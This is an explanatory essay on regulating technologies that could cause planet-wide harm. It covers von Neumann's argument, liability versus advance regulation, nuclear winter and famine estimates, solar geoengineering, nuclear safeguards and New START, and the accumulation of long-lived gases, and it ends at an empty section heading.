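# Regulating technologies that could cause planet-wide harm

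## What planet-wide harm is and why it became possible

Planet-wide harm is serious damage to people or living conditions in most regions of the Earth, from one event or one accumulating cause. A large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a gas that builds up in the air for decades could cause it. The danger is fairly new. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem without putting humanity at risk of extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence, though keeping up the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. This change has led scientists, philosophers and economists to argue that governments should regulate potentially catastrophic technologies before anything goes wrong, because there may be no chance to do so afterwards.

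*Can we survive technology?*, by the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), gave an early general account of how planet-wide harm became possible. Von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, and a computer he designed had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. His essay was less optimistic than the title it ran under, "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, *Fortune* magazine used that title for a collection in which public figures, including the Chief Justice, imagined America in 1980.

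### How technology ran out of room

Von Neumann began with what the industrial revolution had supplied at every stage: cheaper energy, easier control over what people and machines do, and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective, and together they let armies, companies and governments carry out large operations faster. This speed mostly made operations larger rather than shorter, because how long a process takes depends largely on how fast people react, decide and change their habits, and steam engines and telegraphs did not affect that. For example, a ministry could now run a continent in the time it had once needed to run a province.

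A simple calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how quickly greater speed puts the whole planet within reach. An effect that travels at speed *v* for a fixed time *T* reaches everything within a radius of *vT*, an area of roughly π(*vT*)², so ten times the speed covers about a hundred times the area. A courier who rides 100 kilometres a day gets 700 kilometres in a week. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour could reach any point on Earth in 25 hours, because no two points are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Once an effect can reach the whole planet within the fixed time, more speed only reduces the time people have to respond.

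Until the early twentieth century, expansion helped absorb the disruption caused by new technology. New machines upset trades and balances of power, but there was always more territory for the activity to spread into, and larger political units were forming to contain it. When von Neumann wrote that "we are running out of room", the disruption was continuing, but there was nothing left outside the system to absorb it.

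His best evidence came from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be viable military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications might soon have made every country too small, even Russia, without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons completed this process. They also meant that a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

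Peaceful industry was running into the same limit. Von Neumann estimated that carbon dioxide from coal and oil, more than half of it released within the previous generation, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades, and thought that measures in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries.

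Even a well-intentioned, well-designed invention can cause planet-wide harm. Von Neumann argued that energy, automation, communication and climate control share two traits: people can turn each of them to destruction, and their effects can travel from any point on Earth to any other. The bomb was an extreme example of technologies that release energy, some of which are useful. The knowledge needed to improve the climate could also help someone wreck a rival's. The danger therefore grows as technology becomes more useful, and von Neumann called it "intrinsic" to technological power. For the same reason, he doubted that banning particular technologies would work. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reads von Neumann's essay as an argument about technology in general whose concrete worries happened to be nuclear weapons and the climate.

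Nielsen supports the claim with an example from biology. Someone who learns how a virus evades the immune system, in order to deliver a gene therapy, also learns something about making a virus more harmful. He concedes that the image of a dial with a good and a bad direction fits nuclear weapons poorly, because they depend on a chain reaction with an abrupt threshold. He considers it an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall.

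Von Neumann's forecasts have held up less well than the mechanism he described. Energy did not become free, nobody steers the climate on purpose, and 1980 passed without a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the mechanism does not depend on any of these. Its weak point is that faster communication and better control also help people respond to disasters. A laboratory can send a warning, or the genetic sequence of a virus, around the world in seconds. Part of the answer to this objection is von Neumann's own premise that technology leaves some reaction times unchanged, which include those of parliaments and health ministries. Nielsen observes that societies often meet new threats with coordinated action, which can go only as fast as the institutions involved. The strength of this answer depends on how much time a technology leaves to respond, which is half an hour for a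 missile and perhaps several decades for a gas.

### Reach, speed and permanence

Harms differ in how far they extend (*reach*), how fast they arrive compared with the response (*speed*), and whether anyone can undo them (*permanence*). Four examples differ greatly on these measures.

| Harm | Reach | Speed | Permanence | Planet-wide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | One river valley | Hours, often too fast to evacuate everyone | People can rebuild the valley | No |
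| One city-destroying bomb | A city and its surroundings, with fallout downwind | Seconds, so no response can stop it | Survivors can rebuild over years or decades | No |
| Pandemic | Most regions | Weeks to months, usually faster than a new vaccine | The outbreak ends, though the pathogen may stay | Yes |
| Persistent gas | The whole atmosphere | Years to decades, with damage that may show late | Continues long after emissions stop | Yes, once enough has built up |

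The column covers only living conditions, since deaths are permanent in every row. The bomb is marked "no" because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), ruining one city is not the same as ruining a civilization. Nuclear weapons endanger the whole planet in arsenals, or if very many people can each get one. The gas, by contrast, may hurt nobody on the day of its release, but it can still build up to a dangerous level before governments agree on a response.

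The harm an event does can depend heavily on how long its effects last. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. Von Neumann estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen years, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. He put the last Ice Age at fifteen degrees colder than the present.

A scale of severity alone misses some planet-wide harms. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) grades technological disasters in five steps: the destruction of a city, the destruction of large parts of a continent, severe degradation of all human life, human extinction, and the end of all life on Earth. The 1918 influenza, which killed 50 million people by his count, has no obvious place on this scale because it destroyed no territory and human life as a whole recovered. Yet it did serious damage in most regions of the world, so any useful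 definition of planet-wide harm has to include it.

At the upper end there is a number. Bostrom defines *civilizational devastation* as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) that lasts for over a decade. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has a projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026, so the first part of the threshold comes to

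0.15 × 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 billion deaths,

or nearly 25 times the toll of the 1918 influenza. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the two world wars and that influenza combined, by Bostrom's reckoning. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was made good within a few years. Nothing in the twentieth century came close on either count.

Bostrom chose that threshold so that the loss would be large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastically stronger policing and global governance. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, without them, continued technological progress will reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization almost certain. A much smaller potential loss can justify licensing laboratories or inspecting factories. Another pandemic like the 1918 influenza would fall well below his threshold but would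 still justify a good deal of regulation.

### Rules before the harm, payment after it

Governments have two main legal tools against harm. *Advance regulation* means rules that apply before harm occurs, such as licences, tests, limits, inspections and bans. For example, a fire inspector checks a restaurant for sprinklers whether or not it has ever had a fire. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A court would consider the restaurant's sprinklers only after a fire, when deciding whether the owner must pay for the damage.

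In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2012) compares the two approaches using the example of restaurant sprinklers. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, which saves $3,000 in expected harm, so they are worth installing. Under regulation, an owner will install them if inspection is certain and the fine is above $2,000. Under the negligence rule, an owner will install them to avoid a 4% chance of paying $100,000. But regulation costs more to enforce. If it takes $500 to verify one restaurant's sprinklers, the inspector spends $500 on every restaurant, while the court has to check only the 1% that burn despite having sprinklers, for an average of $5 per restaurant.

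Liability costs less to enforce than advance regulation, so anyone who wants advance regulation has to explain why the threat of a lawsuit is not enough. Shavell gives two reasons it might not be, both outside his model. The owner may be unable to pay for the damage, or the victims may be unable to prove who caused it.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, an airline and a passenger agree on a fare, but the family under the flight path hears the noise. Planet-wide harm is an externality that falls on nearly everybody.

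Knowledge or equipment is *dual use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. A locksmithing course, for example, is as useful to a burglar as to someone who wants to help people locked out of their homes. Regulators use this term for von Neumann's intrinsic danger. Dual use makes it difficult to ban a technology's harmful uses without also restricting its beneficial ones.

Regulators instead look for a *control point*, which is a scarce material, machine, supplier or skill that people need to make or obtain a technology, and that regulators can monitor or restrict. The pharmacy counter is a control point for prescription drugs. For nuclear weapons, it is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom notes that a bomb requires several kilograms of this material, which is very hard to produce. Knowledge alone has turned out to be a poor control point. Nielsen recounts that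 a weapons designer's remarks in a 1974 book prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs for home-made bombs, though they lacked the material to build them.

### The argument for acting in advance

With these terms the case for oversight fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some technologies can cause planet-wide harm, whether by intent, by accident or by slow accumulation.
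2. Ordinary incentives, meaning markets and liability, do not prevent it.
3. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Rules can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Governments should regulate a technology before it causes harm if it meets all four conditions. This argument does not apply to a technology that meets only three.

*Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes most of this argument. It argues that protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so even a large country that pays for it captures only a small part of the value, and markets supply too little. It adds that the world cannot rely on trial and error with such catastrophes, and that a political response may come too late if it waits until a technology is about to be developed.

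Most safety has improved through trial and error, so the third premise is the unusual one. The De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, suffered fatal mid-air break-ups soon after it entered service in 1952, and the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. By Nielsen's figures, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the last 50 years. The industry survived each crash and could learn from it, but a large nuclear war might not leave society intact enough to learn. The premise applies less strictly to some other harms. The 1918 influenza killed 50 million people, but the world survived and could learn from it, so for pandemics of that size "cannot correct" means "cannot correct in time to save the people who die".

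The Future of Humanity Institute offers a figure for judging what cost is acceptable. World output of $70 trillion a year, with no growth and a 3% discount rate, has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over a century, and the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion, or $200 billion a year. The 10% comes from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, who were not a random sample. The expected loss is proportional to that probability, so at 1% it would be $20 billion a year. These figures are the value of removing the risk completely, so a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much, minus the benefits it delays.

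## How control over energy can harm the whole planet

One kilogram of uranium-235 can release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tonnes of TNT, but the blast from even the largest bombs reaches only a few tens of kilometres. Nuclear war could do worldwide damage mainly through the fires it starts, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years. Some researchers and companies want to deliberately block a little sunlight to offset global warming. In both cases, a modest amount of material in the upper atmosphere would redirect far more energy than people produce.

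### Why the bomb is so powerful and its blast so local

TNT releases energy when its atoms rearrange their electrons, and each molecule gives about 10 electronvolts, a unit of energy on the scale of single atoms. A uranium-235 nucleus that splits gives about 200 million. Its 92 protons repel one another, and only a short-range nuclear force holds them together. A neutron that strikes the nucleus can stretch it until the repulsion overcomes that force, and the two halves fly apart. Together the pieces have about 0.1% less mass than the original nucleus. A kilogram of uranium therefore loses about 0.9 grams, which Einstein's formula converts into energy:

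*E* = *mc*² = 0.0009 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules, or nearly 20 kilotons of TNT.

Each split also frees two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If two of them do so each time, the number of splits doubles with each generation. About 80 doublings are enough to split all the nuclei in a kilogram, which takes less than a millionth of a second at roughly ten billionths of a second per generation. More than 99% of the energy comes from the last seven generations. If, on average, fewer than one neutron from each split causes another, the reaction dies out.

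A nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself only in a large enough lump of metal. Neutrons escape through the surface but split nuclei throughout the volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The minimum amount, called the critical mass, is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and about 10 for plutonium-239. Bomb designers need less if they compress the metal and surround it with a material that reflects neutrons. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium, but less than one kilogram split before the explosion blew the rest apart.

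The blast is local because it has to fill a volume. A shock wave that has travelled a distance *R* has spread its energy through a volume of air proportional to *R*³. Buildings fail when the energy per unit of volume is above a certain level, so the radius of a given level of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, or yield (*Y*):

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*Y*₂ / *Y*₁)^(1/3), and 1,000^(1/3) = 10.

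A 15-kiloton bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima wrecks ordinary houses out to roughly 1.7 kilometres. The distance that blast damage reaches grows with the cube root of the yield, so the 15-megaton Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was 1,000 times as strong, could do the same damage out to about 17 kilometres. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in clear air the distance at which it starts fires grows faster, more like the square root of the yield. A very large bomb can therefore ignite buildings that its blast leaves standing.

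For the same total yield, many small bombs do more damage than one large one. A hundred 100-kiloton warheads damage nearly five times the area that a single 10-megaton bomb does. But even 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, with no overlap, would flatten houses over only about 150,000 square kilometres, which is the size of Bangladesh, or a thousandth of the Earth's land. Their combined energy equals about eleven seconds of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Fallout travels further than blast, but the most radioactive part comes down within a day, mostly near the explosion.

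### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress requested, describes how the damage could spread. Heat and blast start fires across a city. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with one tall column of rising air that carries soot upwards. How long the soot stays in the air depends mostly on how high it rises. Rain washes most smoke particles out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but the stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up, has almost no rain, and particles can stay there for years.

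Soot can also rise by itself, because it is black and absorbs sunlight, which heats the air around it. Satellites recorded smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 rising from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. After a nuclear war, winds would spread soot at that height around the world, and it would darken and cool countries that had taken no part in the fighting.

In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. It used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, each from a week-long war. The team then fed the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain into models of four major crops and the world's fisheries, and calculated the calories left in each country. The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, with increasing amounts of soot. The last is a global war with attacks on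 seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of world population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
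| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the smallest case, calories from the four crops fall by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest case, they fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years. In an earlier simulation of this period of cold and darkness, known as nuclear winter, sunlight at the surface dropped by around 75% and global rainfall by about 58%, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

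How many people die from the loss of calories depends on how people respond. The Rutgers team assumed that all international food trade stops and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and the rest starve. With perfect sharing between countries, no household waste and all livestock grain diverted to people, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Closed borders therefore greatly worsen the shortage that causes the 2.5 billion deaths in that row. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food even with perfect sharing.

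Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a lasting collapse in world output. The largest war in the table would directly kill about 5% of the population. Counting famine deaths, the total would pass 15% in a war that produced somewhere around 16 million tonnes of soot. A war could also cause a lasting collapse in output without producing any soot.

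Soot also damages the ozone layer, because heating the stratosphere speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), including several members of the Rutgers team, estimate that the 5-million-tonne war would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. They estimate up to 17,000 fewer after the 150-million-tonne war, because that much soot also blocks ultraviolet light. They assumed that people would keep their usual outdoor habits, and they left out deaths from the war and the famine. Both effects on skin cancer are tiny next to the famine, but nobody has yet worked out how the extra ultraviolet light would affect crops.

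### The dispute over how high the soot would go

All the famine estimates assume that soot has already reached the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, questioned that assumption by modelling the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in which a hundred 15-kiloton bombs are used. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres and was quickly removed by rain. In the simulations, the effects on global temperature were significant only in the first five years and much smaller than in earlier work, and no nuclear winter occurred.

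They also put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper part of the weather layer, between 9 and 13 kilometres, and found effects on temperature and rainfall similar to those in the earlier studies. The two camps therefore broadly agree about what soot at high altitude does to the climate. Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* that they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb on a crowded city. Critics of the Los Alamos study, including Alan Robock of Rutgers, objected that it modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square kilometre than a dense South Asian city.

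A third group, Wagman and colleagues, got results on both sides of the dispute. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated individual fire plumes and fed the soot into a climate model. According to the National Academies, the group found negligible effects from weaker fires, whose plumes reached only 2 to 4 kilometres, and growing effects as fires became more intense. Fuel, moisture and wind all affected plume height. Damp air can lift a plume several kilometres higher because water vapour releases heat as it condenses.

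Real fires do not settle how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, which is the disputed height. The Nagasaki fire covered only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, possibly because there was less fuel and hills shielded part of the city. The best modern test is the Australian wildfires, from which the committee calculated that about 28% of the smoke reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 55%.

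The soot models have some errors that overstate how long smoke would last and others that understate it. To reproduce the rise of the Australian smoke, researchers had to assume that only 2.5% of it was black carbon, the part that absorbs most sunlight. Some nuclear-war simulations have treated the smoke as pure black carbon, which would rise much faster and last longer. But a stratosphere model that several of these studies use moves air out of many regions faster than measurements suggest, which would make the smoke disappear too soon.

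The committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided ranking the rival studies. It concluded that uncertainties add up along the chain from bombs to famine, so nobody can precisely predict the outcomes of a particular war. The climate part of the chain is fairly well understood. The least understood parts are the fires at the beginning and human behaviour at both ends. The committee asked US agencies to organise systematic comparisons between models and to map the burnable material in cities. *COMBUST* (2025) begins that mapping with a gridded estimate of burnable material in buildings across the contiguous United States.

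The committee's scenarios also make the 5.3 billion figure look like an extreme case. Its largest war uses 2,000 warheads, assuming countries would fire about half their stockpiles, while the Rutgers case uses 4,400. National Academies members wrote that plausible wars today are far smaller than the ones researchers studied in the 1980s. But famine does not shrink in proportion to the size of the war, because most of the damage depends on how many dense cities burn. In the Rutgers study, 500 weapons put more than a third of humanity at risk.

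Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university and civilian government scientists have generally found severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design US weapons have generally doubted them. The laboratories have a stake in the answer because a first strike is a less credible threat if it could starve the attacker's own population. Ross grants that the laboratory scientists' doubts can still be sound. Their interests are a good reason to check which city they modelled, but the height a smoke plume reaches doesn't depend on who simulates it. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

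The famine estimates assume that this much soot reaches the stratosphere. No one yet knows how likely that is, particularly for a war between India and Pakistan. This uncertainty matters less to the decision to control nuclear weapons than it might seem, because the direct deaths alone would range from tens to hundreds of millions.

### Cooling the planet on purpose

In 1955, von Neumann observed that the climate depends on the fraction of sunlight the Earth absorbs, and that small influences can change this fraction. He suggested spreading thin layers of coloured material over polar ice, at a cost similar to building a railway system. The modern proposal, a form of *solar geoengineering*, is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Carbon dioxide would keep accumulating, but less sunlight would reach the ground.

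A volcano has already tested the principle. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines blew between 15 and 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turned into tiny reflective droplets. Over the following year or so the world cooled by about 0.5°C, and the effect faded as the droplets fell out over the next couple of years. At its peak the haze kept out roughly 3 watts per square metre. Over the whole surface of the Earth that comes to

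3 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts,

or about 75 times humanity's total energy use. Pinatubo also showed that the particles have side effects. They sped up chemical reactions that destroy ozone, and scientists measured substantial losses after the eruption.

Copying the volcano would be cheap by the standards of climate policy. Wake Smith, an aviation specialist, and the economist Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would need about $3.5 billion for development and then an average of $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years. Smith later put the cost of a larger programme at around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. About 50 countries have military budgets above $3 billion, so dozens of governments could pay for at least the early years. There are fewer potential builders than potential funders, because no existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to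 about 20 kilometres and someone would have to design and build a new one.

Those aircraft are the best control point. A serious programme would need thousands of flights a year from airfields in several countries, and other governments would almost certainly notice. Those that objected would have time to protest, impose sanctions or threaten stronger action. A wealthy individual could release some sulphur from balloons but could not change the Earth's temperature unnoticed.

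Agreeing on how much to cool the planet is harder. A country in the tropics and one near the Arctic may want different temperatures, and the particles would also change rainfall. In climate models, a haze confined to the northern hemisphere pushes the tropical rain belt southwards and dries out the Sahel, the strip of Africa just south of the Sahara. A government trying to protect its own people could therefore harm people on another continent.

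The best-known danger is that a programme stops. The particles fall out within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide whose warming they offset remains. If the programme had been holding off one degree of warming, most of that degree could return within a decade or two. The world has recently warmed by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so farmers and ecosystems would face warming several times faster than now. Researchers call this *termination shock*. The more warming a programme offsets, and the longer governments delay cutting emissions because of it, the worse the shock.

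Sceptics of this danger argue that somebody would restart the flights, because the particles would last for months after flights stopped and a programme is cheap enough for many countries to start or resume. This argument is strong if a strike, a coup or one operator's bankruptcy caused the stoppage, but weak if a nuclear war or a severe pandemic grounded aircraft everywhere. Rapid warming would then begin while the survivors were dealing with the first disaster.

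Private efforts have so far been small. The American startup Make Sunsets has sold "cooling credits" since 2022 for balloons that release sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own particles and hopes to sell its services to governments. It raised $60 million in October 2025. Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million in 2025 to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Harvard researchers abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition.

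At the start of 2026, there was no treaty dedicated to solar geoengineering. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 to hold off on large-scale geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, but the decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. A treaty from the 1970s bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but it does not cover a country that sprays particles for peaceful reasons. At the UN Environment Assembly, governments failed in 2019 and 2024 to agree even on a text about studying solar geoengineering. Tennessee and Florida have passed outright bans, but these apply only within their borders, and the particles would spread around the globe.

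### Controlling weapons through their material

Nuclear weapons have a better control point than almost any other dangerous technology because the material they require is hard to make. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest is nearly all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a mass difference of about 1%, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, but extracting it means handling intensely radioactive spent fuel. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment describes a world without this obstacle.

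The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, measures risk in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long considered these figures too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs need less.

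Inspectors check a country's records against what they find. They weigh and sample material, put seals on containers, review camera footage and swab surfaces for stray particles. Small measurement errors matter more at large plants. Engineers designed Japan's Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras and seals where weighing is not precise enough.

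Timing is the other difficulty. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but it estimates that a country could turn the metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Inspections at that stage can raise an alarm and deter a government that fears being caught, but they may come too late to stop it. Inspectors have more time if a country starts with low-enriched uranium for power stations, which takes months to enrich further, although much of the separation work is already done. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors can never treat a civilian enrichment plant as entirely harmless.

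The legal basis for most of these inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and those five states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

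President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. American security guarantees gave Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own, and bombs are expensive. But without the inspections the treaty requires, each of those countries would have had to guess what its neighbours were doing.

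The treaty has also had failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so it did not forbid them to build weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but countries don't have to sign it. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

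The treaty has not disarmed the five either. The National Academies credit it with helping to limit the growth of stockpiles, but the world total kept rising until 1986, sixteen years after the treaty took effect. Xu and colleagues note that the total then fell but has levelled out over the past 15 years, with about 9,600 deployable warheads in June 2025. The large cuts came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow.

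### After New START

The last of those agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026), it had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, with further limits on missiles, bombers and launchers. For the first time since the early 1970s, the two countries have neither binding limits on these forces nor a replacement under negotiation.

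The treaty had been weakening since 2020, when on-site inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and it seems to have mostly done so. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the US State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that there was no large-scale breach.

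In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The United States objects that a two-sided treaty leaves out China. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was inappropriate in 2026, RFE/RL reported. China's growing arsenal is a reason to want a broader treaty, but a weaker reason to give up the existing limits in the meantime.

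Even full compliance with New START would not have removed the danger of planet-wide harm. The treaty let the United States and Russia deploy a combined 3,100 long-range warheads, well above the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. Its main value was that each side knew roughly what the other had and did not need to build more out of fear. Either side can now add warheads to missiles it already has, which takes far less time than building new missiles.

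Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September 2026. The Kremlin's spokesman said then that they should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

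## How control over chemistry can harm the whole planet

Most chemical disasters stay near where they start. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas overnight. The gas killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands, but people in the next city breathed normal air. A gas thins as it spreads, so a cloud that doubles in length, width and height falls to an eighth of its original concentration. A poison also cannot copy itself the way a virus can, so a cloud that has thinned out does not become dangerous again farther away.

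If a gas lasts for years, winds have time to mix it through the whole atmosphere, and each year's emissions add to what is left of earlier ones. Even so, five million tonnes spread evenly through the atmosphere comes to only about one part per billion by weight, usually far too little to poison anybody. A persistent chemical therefore does planet-wide harm only if something magnifies its effect. Chlorine from old refrigerators destroys ozone in a reaction that repeats thousands of times, carbon dioxide traps heat for as long as it stays in the air, and some pesticides reach much higher concentrations in animals than in the water around them.

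### How a long-lived gas builds up

The amount of a gas in the air behaves like the water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Call the amount *S*, yearly emissions *E* and the gas's average lifetime *τ*. Natural processes remove about *S*/*τ* each year, so

yearly change in *S* = *E* − *S*/*τ*.

The amount grows until removal equals emissions, which happens when *S* = *E* × *τ*. Suppose factories emit 100,000 tonnes a year of each of two gases. One is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, and has a lifetime of 50 years. The other has a lifetime of one year.

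CFC: 100,000 tonnes a year × 50 years = 5 million tonnes

Short-lived gas: 100,000 tonnes a year × 1 year = 100,000 tonnes

The CFC also takes much longer to show its full effect. It takes about 115 years to reach 90% of its final level, while the short-lived gas takes a little over two. If the factories then close, 90% of the CFC remains after five years, compared with less than 1% of the short-lived gas. After 50 years, 37% of the CFC is still in the air.

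Real gases followed this pattern after governments restricted them. The table below lists lifetimes and measured falls from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The middle column shows what the formula predicts would have happened if all emissions had stopped in 1993.

| Gas | Lifetime | Predicted fall, 1993–2020, with no emissions | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | 5 years | 99.5% | 99% |
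| Carbon tetrachloride | 30 years | 59% | 27% |
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 40% | 16% |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 23% | 3% |

Atmospheric levels of the long-lived gases fell more slowly than predicted because emissions continued. Developing countries were allowed to make CFCs until 2010, and old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak them.

How long a chemical lasts in the atmosphere can matter more than how much of it is emitted. Total emissions of methyl chloride, most of which comes from oceans, plants and fungi, were about 100 times those of CFC-11 in 2020. But methyl chloride lasts less than a year, and most of it breaks down in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes out the breakdown products. By NOAA's figures, it supplied only about 17% of the chlorine that entered the stratosphere.

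### From safe refrigerant to ozone hole

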